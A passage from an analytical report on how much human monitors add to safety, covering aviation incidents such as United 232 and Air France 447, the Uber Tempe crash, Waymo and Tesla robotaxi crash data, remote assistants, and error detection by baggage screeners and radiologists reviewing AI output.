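The aircraft, a DC-10, was turning right and descending even though the first officer was commanding a left turn and a climb. The captain, Al Haynes, reduced power on the left engine, which stopped the aircraft from rolling over. The autopilot could not have done this because it steered with control surfaces that no longer moved. The automatic throttle controlled speed and was not designed to steer.

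The pilots then taught themselves to steer by giving the two remaining engines different amounts of power. The aircraft also kept pitching slowly up and down, so they added power when the nose fell and reduced it when the nose rose. Denny Fitch, a DC-10 instructor travelling as a passenger, offered to help and took over the throttles. He had read about a 1985 Japan Air Lines crash that also followed a loss of hydraulics, and had practised in a simulator using only the throttles. No automation in service in 1989 could have worked out a new way to control the aircraft.

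Air traffic controllers suggested landing at Sioux City, Iowa. The aircraft reached the runway at about 215 knots, descending at 1,620 feet per minute. The right wing dropped just before touchdown, and the aircraft broke up and caught fire, but 185 people survived.

Other DC-10 pilots later tried to repeat the landing in a simulator. The investigators concluded that nobody could have landed the damaged aircraft successfully and that the crew had "greatly exceeded reasonable expectations". This is strong evidence that the crew saved lives, because without someone working the throttles the aircraft would almost certainly have crashed with no survivors. Measuring their contribution requires counting survivors rather than fatal accidents, since people still died on the flight.

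Haynes put luck first among the reasons so many survived. The weather was clear, the land was flat, and the emergency services were changing shifts, so twice the usual staff were available. Human error had also helped cause the accident, because inspectors had missed a crack in the engine.

Software can also steer an airliner using engine thrust alone. In 1995 NASA used such software to land an MD-11, a later version of the DC-10. The engineers could program a solution because they already knew about the problem, whereas the crew of United 232 had to find one in flight.

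### Qantas 72 and Qantas 32

On Qantas Flight 72, the automation created the danger. In October 2008 the Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data units began to send false readings of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air. The flight control computers were designed to filter out such errors by using a stored earlier value for 1.2 seconds when one unit's reading differed from the others. But the designers had not allowed for repeated false readings 1.2 seconds apart, and these made the computers push the nose down.

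The first sign of trouble was the autopilot disconnecting. The pilots then received warnings that they were flying both too slowly and too fast, a contradiction the automation could not resolve. The captain saw that his display was fluctuating and relied instead on the standby instruments and the first officer's display. He was acting as an independent observer, because this information did not come from the faulty unit.

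About two minutes after the first false readings, the nose suddenly dropped and the aircraft lost 650 feet. The pilots brought it back to its cruising height within 20 seconds. The aircraft lost 400 feet in a second dive, and they recovered in 16 seconds. A second autopilot was available and might also have regained the height, but the captain kept flying by hand so he could react faster to another dive. He then descended cautiously in wide turns and landed at Learmonth in Western Australia.

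The pilots could not prevent the first dive, which came without warning. The dives seriously injured 12 people and slightly injured 107, many of whom were not wearing seat belts. Monitors' coverage will be low for any harm that the machine can do in a second or two, however alert they are.

Other crews have failed to overcome similar faults. On Lion Air Flight 610 in 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in 2019, false angle-of-attack readings also led software to push the nose down, and everyone on board died. Both aircraft had just taken off, so their pilots had much less height and time than the Qantas 72 crew. Chandra and colleagues reviewed all three accidents and concluded that experience helps crews respond well and that time pressure can make them respond worse, though they call such observations somewhat speculative.

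Qantas Flight 32 shows the value of independent information even more clearly. In November 2010 an engine on this Airbus A380 burst shortly after take-off from Singapore, and the crew faced more than 50 failures. The aircraft's warning system displayed an instruction to correct a fuel imbalance by moving fuel from the right wing to the left. One pilot had gone into the cabin and seen fuel leaking from the left wing, so the crew ignored the instruction.

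The crew of Air Transat Flight 236 had received a similar warning over the Atlantic in 2001. They moved fuel from the left wing to the right, where it leaked out through a broken pipe. Both engines eventually stopped, and the pilots glided for 19 minutes to an airport in the Azores and landed with no deaths. Sarter and colleagues count both flights among their 14 rescues. The pilots flew the glide remarkably well, but the crew had first made the fuel shortage worse. Software that simply followed the instructions would have made the same mistake on both flights.

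### Similar failures, different outcomes

To find out why some crews succeed, Sarter and colleagues compared five flights that lost power from both engines.

| Flight | Height at failure | Pilots involved | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACA 110 (1988) | 16,500 feet | 3 | 0 of 45 |
| SAS 751 (1991) | About 3,000 feet | 3 | 0 of 129 |
| Air Transat 236 (2001) | 39,000 and 33,000 feet | 2 | 0 of 306 |
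| Tuninter 1153 (2005) | 23,000 and 22,000 feet | 2 | 16 of 39 |
| TransAsia 235 (2015) | About 1,500 feet | 2 and an observer | 43 of 58 |

The researchers observed that the three successful crews communicated well and stayed calm, while the other two showed panic or confusion. This may well have affected the outcomes, but five flights are too few to establish that. The researchers also knew how each flight had ended when they assessed the crew, and the flights differed in other ways. For example, the Tuninter aircraft came down in the sea 23 nautical miles short of Palermo, whereas the Air Transat aircraft had a runway within reach.

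TransAsia 235 is the clearest case of a harmful intervention. A fault caused an automatic system to stop one engine from producing thrust, and the crew misdiagnosed the problem and shut down the other engine, which was working normally. Airliners are designed to keep flying on one engine, so the aircraft would probably have survived if the pilots had left both engines alone.

The best-known example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. The autopilot disconnected because the airspeed readings had become unreliable. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, the aircraft stalled, and the crew never regained control. Sarter and colleagues suggest that startle contributed, since a sudden shock can impair thinking for 30 seconds or even a minute.

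Pilots can survive the initial failure. In 2015 the crew of ExpressJet Flight 4291 lost reliable airspeed readings at night among thunderstorms. The captain flew by hand while the first officer read out power settings from the checklist, and they asked air traffic controllers for the aircraft's speed and height. Lightning struck the aircraft, but they landed safely in San Antonio. No crew crashed after the airspeed failure in NASA's simulator experiment either.

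Whether the Air France pilots made their flight less safe depends on what they are compared with. The same aircraft with nobody in the cockpit could not have reached Paris, because the autopilot had already switched itself off. But software that held the nose and engine power steady until the airspeed readings recovered might have saved everyone. That response would have taken far less ingenuity than landing United 232, because pilots already had a procedure for unreliable airspeed.

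The number of lives crews saved, minus the number they lost, depends on which flights one includes. United 232 and Air France 447 together give a net loss of 43 lives. Adding Qantas 32, and assuming that all 469 people on board would have died without the crew, turns this into a net gain of 426. A fair total would have to include every flight with a given type of failure, however it ended. For unreliable airspeed, that means also finding the flights that never appeared in an accident file because the pilots followed the checklist and landed normally.

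## Road vehicles with and without a person watching

No airline flies passengers without a pilot, so airline records cannot show how safe airliners would be without one. Robotaxi companies run some cars with a human monitor and others without. An analyst could in principle compare the two accident rates to estimate how much the monitors add to safety, but the companies decide which cars get a monitor, so the two groups may differ in other ways. The companies also publish little about what the monitors do.

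### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system, and an operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

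| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down at the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "unknown" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
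| 1.5 | Places her partly in the car's lane and plans to steer round her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Places her fully in the car's path and holds off braking for one second | Looks up at about this time |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switches off as the operator takes over | Turns the wheel |
| 0 | | Car hits the pedestrian at about 39 mph |
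| 0.7 after | | Brakes |

Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it could not calculate that she was walking into the car's path. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although the company's operators routinely encountered them.

Uber added the one-second pause deliberately because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason, and it relied on the operator to take over if the danger was real. But the car gave no alert when the pause began. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision entirely, and by then braking could no longer do so.

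The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards the console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads, and 23 times in the last three minutes. On the same stretch of road about 23 minutes earlier, she had looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond. Drivers in takeover experiments needed 2.25 seconds on average in urgent situations, so an attentive operator would probably have avoided the pedestrian or hit her at a lower speed.

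Several of Uber's decisions had left the operator as almost the only safeguard. About five months earlier, the company had cut the crew from two people to one so that it could run more test cars. It had cameras facing its operators but rarely checked the recordings, even though its checks between April 2017 and February 2018 had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules. It also switched off the Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements with its emergency braking on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph before impact in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

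Whether the operator made the car less safe depends on the alternative. The same car with an empty seat would have hit the woman at about the same speed, so the operator failed to prevent this accident but did not cause it. A car with nobody watching and Volvo's braking switched on would probably have spared her. The case illustrates how a company can use a monitor to justify a weaker machine, but a single accident does not show how often monitors fail.

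When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again, kept Volvo's automatic emergency braking on and limited speeds to 25 mph. If an operator looked away for several seconds, a new camera system alerted them and sent a report to their supervisor.

### What a disengagement count measures

Companies that test automated cars record disengagements from automated driving, many of which are unnecessary and prevent no accident. Uber's operators could mark each takeover on a tablet as "Critical", for a potential hazard, or "Autonomy", for odd behaviour that was not dangerous.

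The count also leaves out the most important failures, those in which the monitor doesn't take over when needed. During the fatal trip in Tempe, the operator took over once, when the system warned her that it was switching off. The car then drove itself without interruption for 19 minutes, until 0.02 seconds before the impact. Fewer disengagements may therefore mean that the software has improved or that the monitors have stopped paying attention.

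Waymo's figures show that disengagements can far outnumber the accidents they prevent. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, simulated what would have happened after each disengagement in the company's Phoenix area if the operator had done nothing. In more than 99.9 per cent of cases, the car would not have touched anything. They found 27 disengagements that did prevent a contact, which implies more than 27,000 disengagements in total, or at least one every 230 miles or so.

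### Replaying each disengagement

This kind of replay is the best published way to estimate what monitors on the road contribute, because it asks the counterfactual question directly. Schwall and colleagues, who worked for Waymo, did it as follows:

1. They took the car's position, speed and acceleration at the moment the operator disengaged, and the sensor recordings from then on.
2. They ran the software version that the car had been using and simulated where it would have driven over the next few seconds.
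3. They checked whether the simulated car ever overlapped with the recorded position of another road user.
4. If it did, they replaced that road user's recorded movements with a model of how a person would brake or swerve to avoid a collision.
5. If the two still touched, they estimated how severe the impact would have been.

The fourth step is necessary because other people react to what the car does. Suppose the car slows for a pedestrian who is not going to cross, and the operator takes over and drives on. In the replay the car keeps slowing, and the recorded vehicle behind appears to drive through it, although in reality the driver behind would probably have slowed down too.

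Waymo's cars drove 6.1 million miles with operators in 2019. They had 19 contacts, and according to the replays, the operators prevented another 27. Without operators there would have been 46, so the operators' coverage, meaning the share of contacts they prevented, was 59 per cent. They prevented about 4.4 contacts per million miles, though allowing for chance, the long-run rate could plausibly be between 2.9 and 6.4. The operators prevented or softened five of the seven impacts severe enough to set off an airbag.

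In most of the actual contacts, another driver ran into the back of the Waymo, often while it was stopped. An alert operator can do little about these, so the 59 per cent figure depends as much on the traffic in Phoenix as on the operators. The prevented contacts were more varied. In four of them, the Waymo was about to turn right when another driver tried to pass it on that side. In another, someone was driving towards it in the wrong lane late at night. None of the contacts, actual or simulated, would have been expected to cause severe injuries, so the replays provide no estimate of how many deaths operators prevent.

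The results depend on several assumptions. The model gives each road user a single reaction, although real people vary, and a reaction half a second slower could turn a near miss into a crash. Schwall and colleagues assumed that the wrong-way driver would not react at all, because the person seemed to be drunk or very tired. The procedure rechecks apparent collisions, which can remove false ones, but does not recheck apparent misses, some of which may be false too. For example, if an operator took over and sounded the horn, and a drifting driver then returned to their lane, the replay would still show the driver returning, even though nobody sounds a horn in it.

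Finding harmful interventions requires replaying every contact that followed a takeover as if the operator had not intervened. Two of the actual contacts followed a takeover, and in both the simulated impact without the operator was moderately worse. Waymo counted these two by their simulated severity, so its published totals are 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts. The 18 include one contact in a car without an operator.

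That car belonged to a small driverless fleet, whose record offers a rough check on the method. At 46 contacts per 6.1 million miles, the fleet should have had about 0.5 contacts in its 65,000 miles, and it had one. The two figures are compatible, but the fleet drove too few miles to reveal even a large error. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company also tests hard braking on a closed course to confirm that its simulated cars brake like real ones, and it would not judge a car ready on simulation alone.

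Only the company can run these replays, because it owns the software, the recordings and the model of human reactions. An outside auditor with access to all three could repeat the replays under different assumptions. Until one does, the figure of 27 prevented contacts is a careful estimate by an interested party, and it applies to software that was current in 2019.

### Tesla's crashes, with monitors and without

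Tesla has published nothing comparable. Electrek points out that there are no data on how often Tesla's monitors prevent crashes, so only the crashes they failed to prevent can be counted. Jacobs, in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, counts nine reported crashes between July and November 2025, when every robotaxi in Austin had a monitor aboard. Over roughly 500,000 miles, that is about one crash every 55,000 miles, or 18 per million miles.

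Nine crashes are too few to estimate the fleet's crash rate precisely. The 95 per cent interval for a count of nine runs from 4.1 to 17.1, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 34 crashes per million miles. The mileage is also uncertain. Fortune (2026) puts it at about 700,000 paid miles by the end of November, which would lower the estimated rate from 18 to 13.

Tesla began offering rides without a monitor in January 2026, according to EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026). By then its robotaxis in Austin had been in 14 crashes, and CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* dates five of them to December and January. Tesla was only starting to remove the monitors at that time, so most of the apparent sudden increase in crashes probably had another cause or was chance.

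By November 2026 the federal database held 43 reports on Tesla's robotaxis, most of them about minor crashes. UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* gives a median pre-crash speed of 1 mph and a maximum of 29 mph. *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (Alvarez, 2026) describes a summer filing with only two incidents. In both, another driver hit a stationary robotaxi, which a monitor could hardly have prevented.

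These reports cannot be used to calculate a crash rate for cars without monitors, because they also include cars with monitors. Tesla's own safety report leaves out all miles with a monitor and covers 3.11 million driverless miles between January and mid-October, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*. In September, Tesla had announced only one million unsupervised miles, so the two totals may not count the same thing. Tesla reported no injuries over the 3.11 million miles. By the rule of three, this rules out only an injury rate above about one per million miles, which is higher than the 2013 US average for human drivers of 0.77 per million.

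### Waymo's crashes without monitors

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, has made a much better comparison for Waymo. Companies must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, even when they are so minor that an ordinary driver would never report them. IIHS therefore read the reports from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and incidents that were not crashes, and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that only 22 per cent of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged met that standard.

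Waymo's cars were in 64 such crashes over about 50 million miles without a driver. Smart Cities Dive reports a rate of 1.28 per million miles, 68 per cent below the 4.06 for human drivers in the same cities and years. Chance alone could move Waymo's rate only between about 1.0 and 1.6, which is far too little to explain the difference. The study itself, *Rise of the machines* (lead author Eric Teoh), also found that the driverless cars were seldom the striking vehicle or the main contributor to a crash.

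Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the sorting, because the researchers had to judge from short descriptions which crashes a person would have reported. Their standard may understate Waymo's advantage over human drivers, because human drivers fail to report about half of all crashes, including many that they should. IIHS found an 81 per cent reduction in injuries, and Waymo reports 82 per cent from its own analysis.

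This is strong evidence that a car with no human monitor can be safer than a human driver. It does not show whether adding a monitor would make the car safer still, because the study compares Waymo's software with human drivers, not with the same software plus a monitor. A monitor who prevented half of the remaining crashes and caused no new ones would lower the rate from 1.28 to 0.64, but one who intervened clumsily could raise it.

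### Why the comparisons do not isolate the monitor

Tesla's cars with monitors had 18 reported crashes per million miles, about 14 times the rate of 1.28 for Waymo's cars without them. This difference doesn't show that monitors make cars more dangerous, because the two companies' cars also differ in other ways that a fair comparison would need to account for.

The two figures count different things. Jacobs compared all nine of Tesla's crashes with a national average of one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles and found Tesla's cars almost ten times worse than people. If only 22 per cent of the nine were serious enough for a police report, as in the IIHS sample, Tesla would have had two, or 4 per million miles, which is about the same as the IIHS rate for human drivers. Neither comparison is reliable. Two crashes are too few to support a rate, and the 22 per cent comes from years when companies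 had to report more trivial incidents than they do now. But the choice of which crashes to count changes the result here more than a monitor plausibly could.

Monitored and unmonitored cars also differ in their software and the roads they use. Even within Waymo's fleet, the crash rate relative to human drivers was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the figure is based on few miles. An analyst who compared monitored cars in San Francisco with unmonitored ones in Phoenix would mostly be measuring the difference between the two cities.

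The hardest problem in measuring how much monitors contribute to safety is that companies keep them where they trust the system least. Similarly, patients die more often in intensive care than on ordinary wards, but that doesn't show that intensive care harms them. Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi, had eight reported crashes within about two months of entering service. Four happened in the Austin robotaxi service, at 5 mph or less. The other four involved prototypes with a test driver at the wheel, including a collision at 53 mph and both crashes that caused injuries. Tesla used test drivers because it was trying the cars on faster roads and in places where it had no permit to run them without a driver.

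A monitor's ability to intervene also varies from car to car. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the production Cybercab has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals. In one of the four low-speed crashes, the car drove into a large, water-filled pothole in a car park with a monitor aboard. That monitor had less power to prevent an accident than the Uber operator in Tempe, so the two should not count as the same treatment.

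The most promising comparison would be between Waymo's cars with and without a monitor. Of its 89 police-reportable crashes in the IIHS study, 64 happened without a driver and 25 under supervision. But IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for the driverless cars, because companies do not have to report their mileage and Waymo discloses only its driverless miles. If Waymo also disclosed its supervised miles, the other rate would be easy to calculate. The comparison would still be biased if Waymo uses supervision mainly for new cities and untested software, but far more informative than one with Tesla.

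A company could remove the bias by choosing at random which cars carry a monitor each day, with the same software on the same streets. If Waymo's replays were right, the rate of contacts in 2019 would have been 7.5 per million miles without operators and 3.1 with them. By the formula used earlier for airline flights, 4.3 million miles in each group would have been enough to detect this difference. In a mature fleet with 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, it would take about 37 million miles in each group to detect that monitors halved the rate. A company that has driven more than 200 million miles could run a trial that large, though it has no obvious reason to pay for one. It could not feasibly run one large enough to detect an effect on deaths.

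### Remote assistance

Cars with no monitor aboard still get help from remote workers when they are stuck or the situation is unclear. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often this happens. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from his office, gives their answers to his other questions but says all seven refused to answer this one. Nobody outside the companies can therefore calculate how many mistakes the workers make per request, or how many crashes there would be without them.

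Waymo has too few assistants on duty for them to be monitors, so they can only be approvers, who respond to requests from the cars. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about 70 are on duty for some 3,000 robotaxis, or one for every 43 cars. If they divided their time equally, each car would get less than a minute and a half of attention an hour.

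Half of Waymo's assistants work overseas and need a local driving licence but not an American one. A signal takes 250 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and an overseas assistant, compared with 150 for an assistant in the United States. A car at 30 mph covers 3.4 metres in 250 milliseconds. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but concedes that no study has set a limit for remote assistance. Delay should matter much less when a stationary car requests help, as a Waymo did in Austin, where an assistant wrongly told it that a school bus had no active signals. The investigators' preliminary findings do not attribute that error to delay or to unfamiliarity with American roads.

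That incident also bears on the dispute over whether assistants have safety duties, because every company had assured Markey that its software would ignore dangerous advice, but Waymo's car followed it. School buses have remained a problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November, though assistants may not have been involved in every violation.

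If a car is always safe without help, as the companies maintain, its assistants prevent no accidents but may cause some through their advice, so their contribution to safety is zero at best. The companies could reply that assistants are there to keep the service moving, and that a car blocking a junction is itself a hazard. If so, the assistants' advice does affect safety, which is a good reason to hold them to some standard of competence. Markey wants federal rules, and it is hard to see how regulators could write sensible ones without knowing how often assistants intervene.

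Tesla lets remote workers drive its cars at up to 10 mph. By September 2026 it had reported five crashes under remote control, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*. Remote operators hit a metal fence and a construction barricade in Austin, a tree stump in Houston, a parked SUV in Dallas at about 0.4 mph and a rubbish container in an Austin alley at about 1 mph. Engadget reports that a safety monitor was in the car during the first two crashes, so having a monitor on board did not prevent the remote operators' mistakes.

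The five crashes are hard to interpret because Tesla does not disclose how often remote operators take over, and because they do so in the tightest places. The Dallas car had stopped between a concrete mixer and the SUV. Without the operator, it would have stayed there, blocking the street but hitting nothing. Waymo says it does not use remote driving, except for a tool that lets a trained worker move a blocked car forward at up to 2 mph. When Waymo replied to Markey in February, it had not used the tool outside training.

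### Drivers who supervise their own cars

Many ordinary drivers are now human monitors too. Level 2 automation systems, such as Ford's BlueCruise and Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), steer and control speed while the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. IIHS warns that the monotony of supervising wears down attention and that many drivers trust the technology too much, which is consistent with the experiments on test tracks and in simulators.

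The NTSB named driver inattention and overreliance on automation among the causes of crashes in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018. After the Williston crash, it asked six manufacturers to find better ways to detect whether drivers are paying attention and to alert those who are not. Like airline accident files, these investigations leave out the cases in which the person watching prevented a crash.

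Federal crash reports have the same gap on a larger scale. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts 950 airbag crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance in the first nine months of 2026. Crashes rose by 160 per cent on highways and 186 per cent on other roads compared with the year before. Motorhead argues that crashes grew faster than miles. The share of miles driven on city streets also rose, from 36 to 42 per cent in Tesla's reports, so harder driving may explain part of the increase. Neither the software nor the driver prevented these crashes, although some would have been unavoidable for anyone.

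Tesla maintains that cars using the system have far fewer major collisions than human drivers. Even if this is right, the comparison measures what the software adds to a driver, because both groups of cars have a person at the wheel. Measuring what the driver adds would require running the same software on the same roads with nobody at the wheel. Tesla's robotaxi fleet comes closest, but it runs a separate version of the software, according to Notebookcheck, and its driverless cars drive mostly on slow streets in a few cities.

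## People who check AI output: screening, diagnosis and software agents

A driver who supervises a self-driving car may go for years without meeting a dangerous failure, so it is hard to say how many the driver would miss. People who check baggage X-rays, mammograms or an AI system's answers handle thousands of separate items, each with a right answer. Researchers can count what these people miss if they can learn the right answers. They can plant errors, compare two people who checked the same items, or wait for missed errors to come to light.

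### Planted errors

Many airports test their security screeners with software that adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, usually for 1 to 4 per cent of bags. A screener who suspects a weapon presses a button and learns at once whether the software put it there. The hit rate, which is the share of these fictitious weapons that the screener catches, is an estimate of coverage. EU rules require extra training for screeners whose hit rate is too low.

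One screener may get harder images than another, so a fair comparison takes many images. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. They calculated the reliability of the hit rate, meaning the share of the variation between screeners that reflects real differences in skill and not luck. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, provided that the images were hard enough for screeners to miss more than a tenth of them. If a test with reliability r becomes k times as long, its reliability should rise to:

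k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

By this formula, a reliability of 0.8 takes about 170 images and 0.9 takes about 390. Psychologists recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, if a score has consequences for the person tested. At this airport 2.9 per cent of images contained a planted weapon, so a screener would have to check about 13,000 bags to see 390 planted weapons.

Even a precise hit rate is of little use if planted weapons are easier to spot than real ones. Buser and colleagues therefore looked at about 1,200 covert tests, in which recruits tried to smuggle real prohibited items past 474 of the screeners. Screeners with higher hit rates on planted images were more likely to catch the recruits. This is good evidence that the method identifies the better screeners, but it does not show that someone who catches 88 per cent of planted weapons would catch 88 per cent of real ones.

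In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate the realism of 600 planted images from an airport where the average hit rate was 88 per cent. About 34 per cent of the images looked unrealistic. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, it lay in an implausible place, such as on top of a small purse. Even if screeners had caught every unrealistic image, they would still have caught 82 per cent of the realistic ones, so the flaws could have raised the hit rate by at most six points. A bigger worry is that a real attacker might hide a weapon better, or use one unlike any in the stored collection.

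The hit rate also leaves out false alarms. A screener who flagged every bag would catch every planted weapon but bring the checkpoint to a standstill, so airports also need to count the harmless bags each screener flags.

An employer could test people who review AI output in the same way, by planting answers known to be wrong. As with staged failures in a simulator, the planted errors would have to be as hard to notice as the machine's real ones and about as rare.

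### Rare errors are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues were the first in their field to explore it. In their 2005 experiment, people looked for tools among other objects on a noisy background. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. In a later experiment with realistic baggage X-rays, people missed 20 per cent of targets when half the bags contained one and 46 per cent when 2 per cent did.

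One explanation is that when "nothing here" is nearly always the right answer, people learn to stop searching sooner, often before they have looked long enough to find a target.

Adding common targets does not stop people from missing rare ones. Wolfe's team mixed targets of different frequencies so that about half the images contained a target. People missed 11 per cent of the most common kind and 52 per cent of a kind that appeared in 1 per cent of images. An airport that plants mostly familiar guns and knives may therefore learn little about how well its screeners would spot an unusual bomb. Likewise, a reviewer who regularly catches an AI system's spelling mistakes may still overlook its rare invented facts.

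Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found the prevalence effect in professionals too, in this case people who had just learned the job. Hopkin, in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, reports that the screeners worked through five sets of images, and only the fourth contained many banned objects. They spotted a larger share of the objects in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, where banned objects were rare again.

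The best evidence from ordinary work comes from a hospital study, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013). Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising an added case. Even with the additions, only about 1 per cent of the mammograms they read showed cancer. They missed 15 of the 50 added cancers, or 30 per cent. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 mammograms in one sitting, knowing it was a study, and missed an average of 12 per cent of the cancers. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, all six radiologists found the same seven, and at least one found each of the other eight.

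With only 50 cancers, the true miss rate in the clinic could plausibly be from 19 to 44 per cent. The two settings also differed in ways other than how common cancer was. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should have been more motivated when they thought real patients depended on them, which would have made the difference in miss rates smaller. Their argument is convincing, and the result matches the laboratory experiments. False alarms were also less common in the clinic, at 20 per cent of healthy cases compared with 27 per cent, although this could be chance. When errors are rare, a monitor may therefore catch a smaller share of them but also make fewer harmful interventions.

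Radiologists caught 88 per cent of cancers in a special test session, where half the mammograms contained cancer, but 70 per cent in the clinic, where 1 per cent did. A hospital that tested them only in the session would have overestimated the share of cancers they caught in practice. Even so, they missed a cancer in 0.3 per cent of all clinic mammograms (30 per cent of 1 per cent), compared with about 6 per cent in the session (12 per cent of 50 per cent). If people who check AI behave similarly, they will catch a smaller share of a much more accurate system's errors, but far fewer errors will get through in total.

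The effect has proved hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe's team, including pairing two searchers and forcing people to answer more slowly. The only one that worked was giving people occasional bursts of frequent targets with feedback, but it also increased false alarms. Planting test cases does not necessarily improve on simpler safeguards. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that it was no more sensitive than having two people check each mammogram.

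Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Early work suggested that people become more reluctant to report them, whereas *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026) proposes that people mentally disengage from the task. Employers could reduce reluctance by encouraging people to raise the alarm more readily, but this would not stop their minds from wandering.

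### Estimating what two checkers both missed

If nobody has planted errors, two people can check the same items separately, and their overlap gives an estimate of how many errors both missed. Suppose one person finds 40 errors in a batch of AI-written reports, another finds 30, and 24 are the same. The second person found 24 of the first person's 40, or 60 per cent. If that person finds 60 per cent of all errors, their 30 finds imply a total of 50. In general:

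estimated total = (found by first × found by second) / found by both

Together they found 46 different errors (40 + 30 − 24), so about 4 should remain. Ecologists use the same double-observer method to estimate how many animals both observers missed.

The formula assumes that the two people's misses are independent. Suppose instead that 20 of the errors are obvious and both people find them all. Another 50 are subtle. The first person finds 40 per cent of these and the second 20 per cent, independently of each other.

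| Errors | Total | First finds | Second finds | Both find | Neither finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Subtle | 50 | 20 | 10 | 4 | 24 |
| All | 70 | 40 | 30 | 24 | 24 |

The counts are again 40, 30 and 24, so the formula still gives a total of 50. But there are actually 70 errors, so 24 remain undetected instead of 4. This is the covariance problem again, so the estimate should be treated as a minimum if the two people are likely to miss the same errors.

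Figures from Norway's breast screening programme show how far the formula's estimate can be from the actual count when one checker is a machine. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* examined 1,254 known cancers. Radiologists had found 949 at screening. An AI system gave its highest score, 10, to 1,002, including 880 that the radiologists had found. From these counts, the formula gives a total of 1,081, which implies that the radiologists and the AI both missed about 10. In fact, 183 of the known cancers were neither found by the radiologists nor given a score of 10 by the AI.

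Many of the 183 were probably not yet visible, because doctors diagnosed them only after the screening. But even if nine in ten were invisible, 18 would remain, nearly twice the estimate. The system gave a score of 10 to 2,155 of the 13,896 examinations in the sample, so that score is not a diagnosis.

A software update can improve an AI's performance without helping it find more of the cancers that radiologists do not find. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of a screening system. The older version gave its top score to 87.1 per cent of the cancers that radiologists had found, and the newer one to 93.5 per cent. For cancers that came to light between screenings, the figures were 45.0 and 44.5 per cent. Similarly, training the simulated car mostly removed crashes that its monitor would have prevented anyway.

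### The Swedish mammography trial

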